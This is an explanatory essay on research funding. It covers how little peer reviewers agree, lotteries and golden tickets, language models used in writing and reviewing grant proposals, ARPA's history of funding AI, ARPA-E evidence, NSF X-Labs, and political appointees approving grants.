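In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested how well reviewers agree by recreating NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than their scores for two different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, so the experiment shows that reviewers can't agree on how to rank good proposals, but it didn't test whether they can recognize bad ones.

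Other evidence suggests that they can. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time for the weaker applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the top-scoring ones.

British figures cover a wider range of proposals. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, obtained the scores for 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The average correlation between two outside reviewers' scores was 0.24. Members of the final panels agreed more, with a correlation of 0.38, but they had seen the outside reviewers' scores first, which would tend to make their own scores more alike.

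Averaging several reviewers cancels out some of the noise. If the correlation between two reviewers is ρ, and two separate groups of k reviewers score the same proposals, the correlation between the groups' averages is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table applies this formula to the British figure of 0.24. The last column assumes bell-shaped scores and reviewers who work independently.

| Reviewers per proposal | Correlation between two groups' averages | Share of one group's top fifth that the other group would also choose |
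|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 61% |

Pure chance would give 20 percent. With three reviewers, more than half of the winners would have lost with a different group of reviewers. If the NSF's reviewers agree as little as the British ones, cutting their number from three to two makes the outcome noticeably more random. Ten reviewers would do much better, but few agencies could find that many for every proposal.

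In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its own peer review by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and one rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, it again found that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference, later compared that year's reviewer quality scores with citations. The scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers.

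These reviewers were judging papers, with the results in front of them. Reviewers of grant proposals have to guess the results, so agreement about AI grants could well be lower.

Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found less disagreement among reviewers of 24,897 applications to a European fellowship program. The three reviewers of a typical proposal differed from their average by only 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. But if most proposals score between 75 and 95, reviewers whose scores are that close can still rank them quite differently.

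There may be no easy way to make reviewers agree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) tested many possible explanations, including expertise and experience, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, and found that most of the effects were small.

### Szilard's objection

The physicist Leo Szilard satirized grant committees in "The Mark Gable Foundation," a story dated 1948 and excerpted by Roots of Progress. A rich man asks the narrator how to slow down scientific progress. The narrator advises him to give away $30 million a year in grants and have the most active scientists leave their laboratories to judge the applications. The best scientists would be busy on committees, while everyone else worked on fashionable problems that were sure to produce publishable results. Output might rise for a few years, but soon "science would dry out."

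Science didn't dry out under such committees. NIH has used them for decades, and Azoulay and colleagues still found that companies took out more patents in the fields where NIH spent more. But Szilard's story also contains two narrower claims: that committees favor safe ideas and that they waste scientists' time.

The best test of the first claim is an experiment at a leading research university. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own specialty. Because the assignment was random, stricter reviewers can't explain the novel proposals' lower scores. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the reviewers were wrong, since a highly novel idea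 may also be more likely to fail.

Li and Agha's results count against Szilard. Better scores predicted the most-cited papers even more strongly than they predicted citations in general. A grant scored near the very top produced about twice as many papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations as an average grant, and most of that difference was between the very top and the 10th percentile. Panels that punished ambition shouldn't be so good at picking work that becomes highly cited. But Li and Agha could study only grants that NIH funded, so their data leave out ideas that panels rejected or that scientists never dared to submit.

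Changing the terms of a grant may matter more than changing who reads the application. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and depended mainly on NIH grants. The institute supports a person for five years instead of a specific project, is lenient at the first renewal, and reduces the money gradually if it decides to stop.

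The Howard Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more flops, as expected if they were taking more risks. But the institute didn't choose them at random, and its support is generous, so unmeasured talent or extra money may have contributed to their success along with the freedom to fail. Scientists also judge who gets this funding, so the comparison supports block grants and patient funding more than it counts against peer review.

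Szilard's complaint about wasted time has held up better. Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed Australian medical researchers and estimated that an application took an average of 34 working days. The 3,727 applications in one year's competition took about 550 working years. If one in five applications succeeds, that amounts to 170 days of work for each grant awarded. At NIH's recent success rate of 13 percent, it would be about 260 days, more than a working year.

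Some of that time is useful, because writing a proposal forces a scientist to plan the work. But Gross and Bergstrom (2019) used a mathematical model of grant competitions to show that, when few applicants can win, the effort they spend competing can cancel out much of the scientific value of the grants.

### Lotteries and official discretion

If scores do so little to predict which good applications will succeed, an agency could choose among them by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers only identify the top 20 percent, and that the agency could then choose from that group at random or according to its own priorities.

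Choosing at random would make the funded projects slightly worse on average. In the earlier example, the correlation between scores and success within the top fifth was 0.15. An agency that funded the better-scoring half of that group would get projects averaging only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than a random half. Li and Agha found that the very best scores are more informative, so it makes sense to fund those proposals outright and use the lottery for the middle.

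The Swiss National Science Foundation does roughly this. It estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal that accounts for how much the reviewers disagreed. It funds proposals clearly above the cutoff, rejects those clearly below it, and can draw lots among those whose range includes it. New Zealand's Health Research Council awards its Explorer Grants by lottery to proposals that pass a panel's check. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants, 63 percent accepted a lottery for these grants and 25 percent opposed it. But most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they worked on the application, since they still had to satisfy the panel.

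Lotteries can spare reviewers from ranking near-ties, but they don't necessarily save applicants time. They may attract more applications, because a merely adequate proposal has a better chance. Neither scheme was designed to show whether the winners produce better science than a panel's choices would have. Other funders instead give individual reviewers more influence, through a "golden ticket" that can rescue a proposal their colleagues dislike.

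NIH has responded to the weakness of the scores by giving officials more discretion. In August 2026 it proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles, even to its own program officers. They would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or not discussed. NIH argued that the scores were imprecise, that officials should pay more attention to the written critiques, and that the NSF and the Department of Energy already worked this way.

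At a 13 percent success rate, about half of the "most competitive" applications would go unfunded, and officials would choose among them without knowing which was at the 1st percentile and which at the 24th. The policy would therefore hide the difference between the very best scores and the rest, which is where Li and Agha found the scores most useful. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that outsiders would also find it harder to tell when officials had departed from the panel's judgment. A lottery also treats similar applications as ties, but it gives nobody a chance to favor a particular laboratory, which matters more if a political appointee must also approve the award.

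### Language models in applications and reviews

Panels have always relied on the effort of writing proposals to limit how many they have to read. Language models have removed much of that effort. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, with increases ranging from 14 percent for one British fellowship to 142 percent for the European Marie Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the research, think AI caused a significant part of the increase, though they accept that there could be other causes.

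Some competitions are already close to lotteries. Science|Business' *High demand means that only 2.8% of applicants will receive ARPA-style European Innovation Council funding* describes a call that drew 709 proposals for 20 grants. Even if each proposal took only a week to write, applicants spent about 35 weeks writing for every grant awarded.

#### What happens to the ideas

Language models may also be making proposals more alike. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities and 131,000 public NSF and NIH awards. They estimated how much of each abstract a model had written by comparing its vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and that of the same 2021 abstracts rewritten by a language model. Use of the models rose sharply from 2023. They also measured how much each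 abstract differed from work the same agency had funded the year before.

When a scientist used language models more heavily, their project tended to be closer to recently funded work. Going from light to heavy use (the 25th to the 75th percentile) lowered an award's distinctiveness ranking by about 5 places out of 100 at the NSF and about 4 at the NIH. Style alone doesn't explain this, because when Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts' distinctiveness hardly changed.

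Applications with heavy use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win NIH funding, a large difference when fewer than one in five applications succeeds. NIH grants with heavy use produced about 5 percent more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. At the NSF, heavy use had no detectable link with either funding success or publications.

Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) overstates the evidence. Qian and colleagues compared each scientist's proposals with that same scientist's other proposals, which rules out fixed differences between people. But scientists may use a language model more often when a project is already routine. There had also been only a year or two for papers to appear. Even so, the pattern at NIH looks much like what Szilard predicted, with safer proposals, more papers and no increase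 in breakthroughs.

#### Models as reviewers

Funders have started to use language models to cope with the large number of applications. Thelwall and colleagues had several models score the British applications. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from Google that could run inside the funder's secure system. Its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with those of an individual outside reviewer, not far below the 0.24 between two human reviewers. The gap was much wider for members of the final panels, with a correlation of 0.14 between the model and a panelist and 0.38 between two panelists. These figures probably understate what a funder could achieve now, because the models saw only two sections of each application and the best systems of late 2026 are far more capable.

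Matching human reviewers is also a modest goal, because their scores predict little. A model that forecast the results of the research would be more useful, but Thelwall and colleagues had no data on results, so they couldn't test for that.

How a funder uses the scores matters as much as their accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) describes how La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses language models to pick out the weakest proposals. Two human experts then briefly review those proposals, and the foundation rejects one at this stage only if both agree with the model. By contrast, an AI tool rejected half of the proposals in a British cybersecurity competition before any human had read them, according to *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

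The risk of the second approach can be estimated from Gemma 3's scores, which had a correlation of 0.26 with the average of the human reviewers' scores. A funder that used a tool of that quality to reject half of its proposals would lose about 35 percent of those the reviewers would have put in their top fifth. The tool in the cybersecurity competition may have been better, but without human checks nobody would know which good proposals it had rejected.

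Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* reports that Rees and Wilsdon warn of "quality compression". If AI makes every proposal look competent, scores will bunch together, and panels will have the same trouble with all proposals that they have with the top fifth. Rees and Wilsdon suggest using AI to check applicants' claims against their past work, but acknowledge that this could favor scientists who have already succeeded. The check could also lose much of the panels' predictive power. Most of the predictive power that Li and Agha measured remained after they accounted for the applicant's record, and it would be lost if panels could no longer tell from proposals how good the ideas were.

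## Program managers who choose alone: ARPA and its successors

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which paid for most early American AI research, hardly used review panels. The government created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised Washington by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and renamed it DARPA in 1972. In 1962 ARPA opened an Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to support computing. The office's directors decided largely on their own which laboratories to fund and how much to give them.

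### How the office worked

Before 1962, AI researchers had little funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field. A year later, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on an oral agreement. The agreement got them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a chapter of its history of computing.

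IPTO's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, believed that AI would lead to better systems for commanding troops, and counted almost any work on reasoning, language or vision as relevant. The office's largest early commitment was Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to use one computer at the same time and received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. It spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That was roughly $770,000 a year, a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

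Only the head of the office and the director of ARPA had to approve a program's budget. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), another chapter of the same study, describes how the managers used this freedom. Most came from research for a short tour of duty. They picked up ideas from the laboratories, turned them into programs, and then let the researchers pursue open-ended projects. The NSF, by contrast, made much smaller awards to individual scientists at many universities, and relied mainly on peer review to choose them.

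Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* gives a less flattering account of the same freedom. ARPA funded well-connected groups without holding a formal competition or asking them to promise particular results. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, later wrote that if the field served the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master." Licklider had taught at MIT before joining ARPA, where he gave MIT a great deal of money. He went back to MIT to run Project MAC and later returned to ARPA for a second term. Most agencies today would not let a reviewer with those ties score MIT's application.

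### What the money produced

Stanford became the third major center after McCarthy moved there in 1963. Its AI laboratory used a bigger allocation from IPTO in 1965 to upgrade its computers and start five large team projects. Allen Newell, a founder of the center at Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon), wrote that nothing like ARPA's support had been in the founders' "wildest imaginings." From 1966 a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built Shakey, a mobile robot, and made lasting advances in machine vision and automatic planning. ARPA also took over part of the funding of DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules and led to the commercial expert systems of the 1980s.

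Project MAC produced MULTICS, a system that eventually supported 1,000 users, and helped start an industry selling shared computer time. The ARPANET, which ARPA built to link its laboratories, grew into the internet. AI researchers depended on both, although neither was an AI project.

The National Research Council credited ARPA above all with creating a discipline. The main centers trained large numbers of doctoral students, who took AI to other universities and into companies. The Council called the returns on this public investment "clearly enormous." This was an informed judgment, not a measurement, and the Council wrote elsewhere in the same study that the benefits of computing research were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to quantify. One former ARPA director, who is not a neutral judge, reportedly said that a single logistics program, used to move troops and supplies in the 1990–91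 Gulf War, had repaid everything the agency ever spent on AI.

The stronger evidence that ARPA made a difference is that companies cut back their own AI research. Scientists at IBM and Bell Laboratories had helped launch AI in the 1950s, but around 1960 an internal IBM report argued against broad support for the field. Both companies scaled back once it became clear that basic AI research might not lead to a product for more than a decade. Someone else was therefore unlikely to have paid for the same work, much less likely than for mainstream AI research in 2026.

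ARPA's IPTO funded people who had already shown their ability with very little funding. By 1956, Newell and Herbert Simon had used Air Force money to write the Logic Theorist, often called the first AI program. McCarthy began LISP, the field's main programming language for decades, in 1958.

### A small circle of laboratories

According to the National Research Council, ARPA "definitely created a two-tier system." MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and SRI were in the top tier, and nine other universities, including Columbia, Texas and Illinois, were in the second. Concentrating the money gave the leading laboratories expensive computers and enough people to work on several related problems together, which small grants could not have done. But the founders of the three university laboratories all wanted to program computers with explicit symbols and rules of logic. According to Communications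 of the ACM, they preferred this to training networks of simulated neurons, the approach that led to today's AI. A scientist with a different approach had few other places to ask for money on that scale.

Computing researchers still had other agencies to ask for money, though fewer of them, and the field benefited. In the 1970s Michael Stonebraker of the University of California, Berkeley, sought funding for Ingres, a new kind of database that let users combine tables of data freely. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research declined because the Defense Department was already paying for other database research. The NSF, an Air Force research office and a different Navy command paid instead, and relational databases became a multibillion-dollar industry. The National Research Council concluded that no single approach to funding could support a healthy field. A manager who chooses alone will make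 mistakes like this one, but they do much less damage when a researcher can take the idea to another agency.

The laboratories' dependence on one agency also exposed them to changes in its politics. In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. Military support for basic research fell quickly, and several computer science programs moved to the NSF. Lawrence Roberts, who took over IPTO in 1969, had given AI its own budget line, which made AI spending easier for Congress and the Pentagon to examine.

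Funding for the three big university laboratories did not fall much, but researchers now had to write interim reports and show tangible results. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, pressed for relevance. DARPA program managers still have to answer a list of questions known as the Heilmeier Catechism, about what gap a program would fill and why that matters. SRI suffered more than the universities because it had committed itself to robotics, and DARPA moved money out of that area. The few people who could start a program with two signatures could also end it if they changed their minds.

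### Speech understanding, 1971–1976

Roberts also started the program that best shows how hard it is to judge a manager's choice. In 1971 he decided, against expert consensus, that DARPA should build a computer that could understand continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had publicly attacked the "mad scientists" and untrustworthy engineers who thought such a machine possible.

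Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people about a restricted subject. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, mostly to five groups, and planned a second five-year program.

The groups demonstrated their systems in 1976. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. SRI and its partner never tested theirs. DARPA and the researchers had not settled at the start exactly how to test the systems, and they disagreed about whether HARPY had passed. Some of DARPA's own managers believed that the program had failed, and the agency canceled the second phase. Licklider said later that the project had met its main objectives.

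Its most valuable result came from two graduate students whom no official had singled out. James and Janet Baker moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had speech experts and enough computing power, both of which DARPA was paying for. Most of their colleagues were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and of the subject being discussed. The Bakers instead used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that uses the sounds and how often words follow one another to estimate which words a speaker most likely said. Their approach was very different from other AI research at Carnegie Mellon, and it soon outperformed the alternatives.

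The Bakers went to IBM in 1975, where their program needed about an hour to decode a sentence, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997, 22 years after they finished their doctorates, the company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The National Research Council traces that product directly to the DARPA project, though an evaluator in 1976 would have had good reason to judge the project a failure.

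DARPA's causal role in this is less certain. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had worked out much of the underlying theory, and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed statistical speech recognition with IBM's own money after DARPA left. Without the program, someone would probably have built a dictation machine by similar methods, perhaps a few years later.

DARPA learned from its earlier speech recognition program. When it returned to the field in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Every year DARPA and the government's standards bureau tested all the systems on the same material, and companies and foreign universities joined in. Good techniques spread quickly because everyone could see which ones had won. Critics objected that everyone then copied the winners and fewer people explored other approaches. This was a real drawback, since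 hidden Markov models had themselves come from outside the mainstream.

### Driverless vehicles, 2004–2007

For its driverless-vehicle prizes, DARPA's managers picked the problem and wrote the rules but did not choose the researchers. Anyone who met the entry requirements could compete. The first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course fastest without a driver. Of the fifteen vehicles that started, Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, but it got stuck after little more than seven miles, and DARPA did not award the prize.

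DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race in October 2005 over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours. While driving, it used laser measurements of the ground just ahead to train its vision system to recognize drivable terrain farther away. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize, ahead of Stanford.

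Kratsios credits the Grand Challenge with creating an entire industry, and there is a good case for that. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams when it began its driverless car project, which became Waymo, in 2009. The prizes also avoided a quarrel like the one that ended the speech program, because nobody could dispute which vehicles had crossed the finish line.

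The contests are weaker evidence that prizes can replace other funding. The two universities that won had been among IPTO's favorites since the 1960s, and Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, largely with DARPA's money. For the 2007 race, DARPA also paid some teams up to $1 million each in advance. The contests brought in newcomers and focused everyone's effort on a deadline, but the winning laboratories had developed with the support of block grants.

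### Measured evidence from ARPA-E

Histories like these cannot show whether a manager would have done better or worse than a panel with the same proposals. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which Congress modeled on DARPA and first funded in 2009. Outside experts score ARPA-E's proposals, but its program directors can overrule the scores, so the agency has records of both the reviewers' scores and the director's decisions.

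Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used that record in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018) to compare the projects the directors picked with those that would have won on average scores alone. The directors favored proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Averaging hides such disagreement, but the directors took it as a sign that an idea might be unusual. They chose a more uncertain and more creative set of projects than average scores would have produced.

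This finding describes what the directors chose, not whether their choices paid off. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) studied how 25 clean-energy startups fared after winning ARPA-E funding in 2010. The winners later patented more than both rejected applicants and similar startups that had never won ARPA-E money. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not clearly better than the other startups. With only 25 companies, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. It also can't separate the effect of the directors' skill at choosing from the effects of the money and of ARPA-E's close supervision, in which directors revise a project's milestones and can end it early.

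In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued that this way of working requires an agency with few administrative constraints and program directors with the authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively. They proposed three conditions for using it. The research should serve a definite mission, because a director needs some basis for preferring one project to another. The technology should be young, when progress is slow and nobody yet knows which approach will succeed. And something should be keeping good ideas from finding support on their own, such as a gap between academic fields or between universities and industry.

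AI in 1962 met all three conditions. Mainstream AI development in 2026 fails at least the last, because companies are investing heavily in it. A neglected approach to AI, or a safety method that no company can sell, would be a better candidate.

### Golden tickets

The White House took up the case for individual judgment in July 2026. Kratsios argued in *Science: A New Golden Age* that review panels protect agencies from blame. If a bold project fails, Congress may ask who approved it, but nobody is punished for rejecting a breakthrough. An agency that follows its panel can say the scientific community made the decision. He recommended more agencies on the ARPA model and a career path that would make program management one of the most sought-after jobs in science.

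He also proposed smaller changes to ordinary peer review that give one person's view more weight. The best known is the golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal the panel would turn down. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on NIH's scale, where 1 is best. The first gets 1, 6 and 7, for an average of 4.7, and the second gets 4 from everyone. The panel would fund the second, but the reviewer who gave the first a 1 could use a ticket to fund it as well. A private foundation in Denmark has tried this, along with hiding applicants' names and careers from the reviewers. The NSF has begun a pilot.

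A golden ticket system will sometimes fund a proposal because one reviewer was mistakenly enthusiastic about it. If reviewers agree as little as those of the British research councils, the most favorable of three scores is, on average, about three-quarters of a standard deviation more favorable than the score a very large group of reviewers would give. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket should help, because it gives them a reason to save it for a proposal that seems exceptional. An agency could test whether this helps enough. Kratsios suggested that NIH assign golden tickets to some of its panels at random and compare the novelty and citations of the research that panels with and without tickets fund.

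Other proposals in the White House report remove the panel altogether. Under regranting, an agency gives scientists money to pass on to people they think are promising. Kratsios also cited a privately funded program that decided in 48 hours on applications that took 30 minutes to write. On the day the report came out, the White House gave science agencies 90 days to draw up plans for new funding mechanisms and other changes (McKenzie, 2026, *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*).

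### X-Labs

The largest of the new experiments is the NSF's X-Labs program, worth up to $1.5 billion. An X-Lab is an independent team of full-time scientists and engineers that receives multi-year funding to solve a technical problem. The idea grew out of focused research organizations, which are nonprofit research startups that try to remove one obstacle, such as a missing dataset or an expensive instrument, and then close. These organizations are meant for projects too big for a university grant and not profitable enough for a company.

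The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had proposed funding 25 X-Labs at $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years. A small group of outstanding reviewers would choose the labs through "taste-based evaluations," and no more than 70 percent of the labs would win a second term. IFP argued that DARPA could not fill this role because it now funds projects and does not support whole institutions for long. In that respect, X-Labs resemble the IPTO of the 1960s more than today's DARPA. Even at the lowest rate, IFP's plan would have cost $1.75 billion, so the NSF will have to fund fewer labs, give them less money or support them for a shorter time.

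The NSF asked for proposals on May 14, 2026, according to the Substack essay *the institute for progress and science*. It pays the labs as they reach agreed milestones, under a flexible legal authority that exempts it from many of the usual rules for grants. Adam Russell, who runs the program, previously worked at DARPA and two other agencies of the same type. He told Ruiz (2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*) that the attraction was the chance to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects." Each selected team first gets about nine months, called Phase 0, to make some technical progress and work out how to organize its lab.

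#### The objections and a reply

The economist Pierre Azoulay, whose research on patient funding is among the best evidence for such experiments, opposed this one. In an essay in *Science* he questioned whether government funding was the right way to expand independent labs. *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (2026), a blog post, summarizes what appears to be the same essay. According to the post, the author accepts that grants are bureaucratic, conservative and wasteful of scientists' time, but thinks that institutes with block funding would have their own bureaucracy. They could create new hierarchies, become rigid, and give power and patronage to people who answer to no one. In the author's view, grants at least leave scientists free to move and to think independently.

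This is compatible with Azoulay's earlier findings, because the Howard Hughes money he studied went to individual scientists. An X-Lab's award goes to an organization, whose leaders decide what everyone else works on. A junior scientist with an unpopular idea might find it easier to persuade one of several agencies than to persuade a single set of leaders.

Daniel Correa of the Federation of American Scientists, who had helped to promote focused research organizations since 2020, replied to the critics in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. Correa (2026) argued that philanthropists had already tested the model through one nonprofit, Convergent Research, which had launched ten such organizations whose early results included a 27-fold cut in the cost of measuring proteins. He also said that the program would take only about 2 percent of the NSF's budget, and that the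 money came from the NSF's technology directorate, which Congress had created to try new methods, and not from ordinary research grants.

The 2 percent figure holds only if the NSF, whose budget is about $9 billion a year, spreads the $1.5 billion over roughly eight years. The separate budgets are also only partly reassuring, because the technology directorate could have spent the money on university research too. Correa's strongest argument is that a small, time-limited program is a reasonable way to find out whether Azoulay is right. The early successes he lists come from organizations that philanthropists picked carefully, and a government program several times larger may not find teams as good.

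Correa conceded that the NSF had not yet shown how it would hold the labs accountable. He wanted the public to know what each lab received and produced, without officials having to approve every step. Accountability was a more sensitive issue because the Trump administration was also seeking more political control over grants. Neal Lane, a former NSF director and presidential science adviser, criticized X-Labs as well, in Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* (2026).

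#### The first awards

On December 7, 2026, the NSF announced plans to make Phase 0 awards to seven teams working on scientific instruments, the first of five topics, which also include AI for physical systems. Convergent Research and MIT, neither of them new to research funding, each lead one of the seven teams. Convergent's team plans to map proteins and sugars inside tissue one molecule at a time, and MIT's is developing microscopes that rely on AI.

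The awards are small so far. Qualla Labs, a University of Chicago spinout that uses fluorescent proteins as quantum sensors, expects up to $1.5 million, according to the Chicago Quantum Exchange. If all seven teams receive that much, the NSF will have committed less than 1 percent of the $1.5 billion. Decisions about which labs get or lose long-term money, which would test Azoulay's objection, are at least nine months away.

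### When one judge does better than a panel

Panels have the advantage of averaging several opinions. At the British reviewers' level of agreement, one reviewer's score correlates at about 0.49 with the score that a very large group would give, and the average of three reviewers' scores correlates at about 0.70. A program manager therefore has to know a good deal more than a typical reviewer to match a panel of three. That is plausible for someone who works on one field full time, visits the laboratories and sees which projects are stalling, but much less so for an official who handles hundreds of applications across many fields.

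The manager's advantage is greatest when a few successes are worth more than everything else combined. For example, two kinds of project might cost the same. A safe one has a 50 percent chance of producing something worth $10 million, an expected value of $5 million. A long shot has a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $200 million, an expected value of $10 million. Most reviewers would correctly say that the long shot will probably fail, and a panel that rewards the likelihood of success will turn it down. A manager responsible for a whole portfolio can see that long shots are worth twice as much on average.

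But a manager who funds 20 of these long shots still has a 36 percent chance of ending up with nothing. The agency has to tolerate that, or its managers will soon become as cautious as any panel. It also has to tell bad luck from bad judgment, which is almost impossible from 20 projects.

The same arithmetic makes ARPA's record hard to interpret. If ten agencies each funded 20 long shots, six or seven of the agencies would probably have at least one great success, even if all their managers were equally skilled. Historians would study those agencies and forget the others. DARPA's reputation rests on a handful of spectacular results, and nobody has made a complete list of the projects its managers funded that failed.

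Several other differences favored ARPA. Its managers backed scientists who were already outstanding and might have done well under any system that gave them as much money. Licklider and his successors were also leading computer scientists themselves, who came because they could shape a new field. An agency that gives the same powers to less able people should expect worse results. ARPA also began when computing was young and many important things were left to discover. The NSF's panels had less money per project and had to serve every kind of science. The record supports giving a capable manager a large budget in a young field with other funders nearby, but it doesn't show that managers would choose better than panels from the same proposals.

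An agency could compare the two methods by randomly assigning some awards to managers and others to panels. Kratsios suggested that the military do roughly this, by varying how much discretion its program managers have and comparing the results. In October 2026 the NSF said that it would set up an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding research, and would publish its findings. Such trials can measure novelty and citations within a few years, but products can take much longer. The Bakers' speech recognition took about 22 years to reach the market.

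## When political appointees approve grants

Program managers and political appointees can both overrule a review panel. A manager at DARPA might turn down a well-reviewed proposal because the method looks unlikely to work, while an appointee might do so because the president doesn't want the government to pay for research on that subject. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have an appointee, or someone the appointee designates, review every competitive grant before awarding it.

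### Who decides, and on what grounds

The order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025) defines a senior appointee by how the person got the job rather than by training. The term covers anyone the president appointed and political appointees in the upper ranks of the civil service. At least one expert in the field must review each science grant, but that expert can be a panel member or program officer who has no say in the final decision.

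The appointee checks that an award fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Where applicable, the award must also "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities." Peer review is only advisory, and appointees may not "routinely defer" to it. An appointee who knows nothing about machine learning may agree with the reviewers in a particular case but can't follow them as a rule. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) called this a marked departure from earlier practice, in which career experts and peer reviewers judged proposals on merit, impact and the purpose Congress had set.

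| | DARPA program manager | Appointee under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Technical, usually in research | Any |
| Main question | Could this approach solve the problem? | Does this award fit the president's policies? |
| Workload | A few programs | Potentially every competitive grant at the agency |

Applicants have little recourse. A scientist can ask NIH or the NSF to reconsider a rejection if the review was flawed, for example because a reviewer had a conflict of interest, but a successful appeal usually leads only to a new review. The order gives applicants no new right to any particular level of review.

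The workload also affects how appointees decide. NIH funds tens of thousands of grants a year. An official who spent 15 minutes on each of 20,000 grants would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Appointees will have to delegate most of the work or rely on shortcuts, such as keyword searches and lists of suspect grants. Officials had already used lists to cancel grants a few months before the order.

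### The terminations of 2025

In April and May 2025 the NSF ended more than a thousand grants. Staff affiliated with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort, had arrived at the agency around April. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages that Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, obtained through a records request. The messages suggest that Zachary Terrell, one of the DOGE affiliates, recommended ending grants in programs Congress had required, and used a list from the Florida governor's office. On May 19 Terrell wrote, "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants," and added that they should be terminated.

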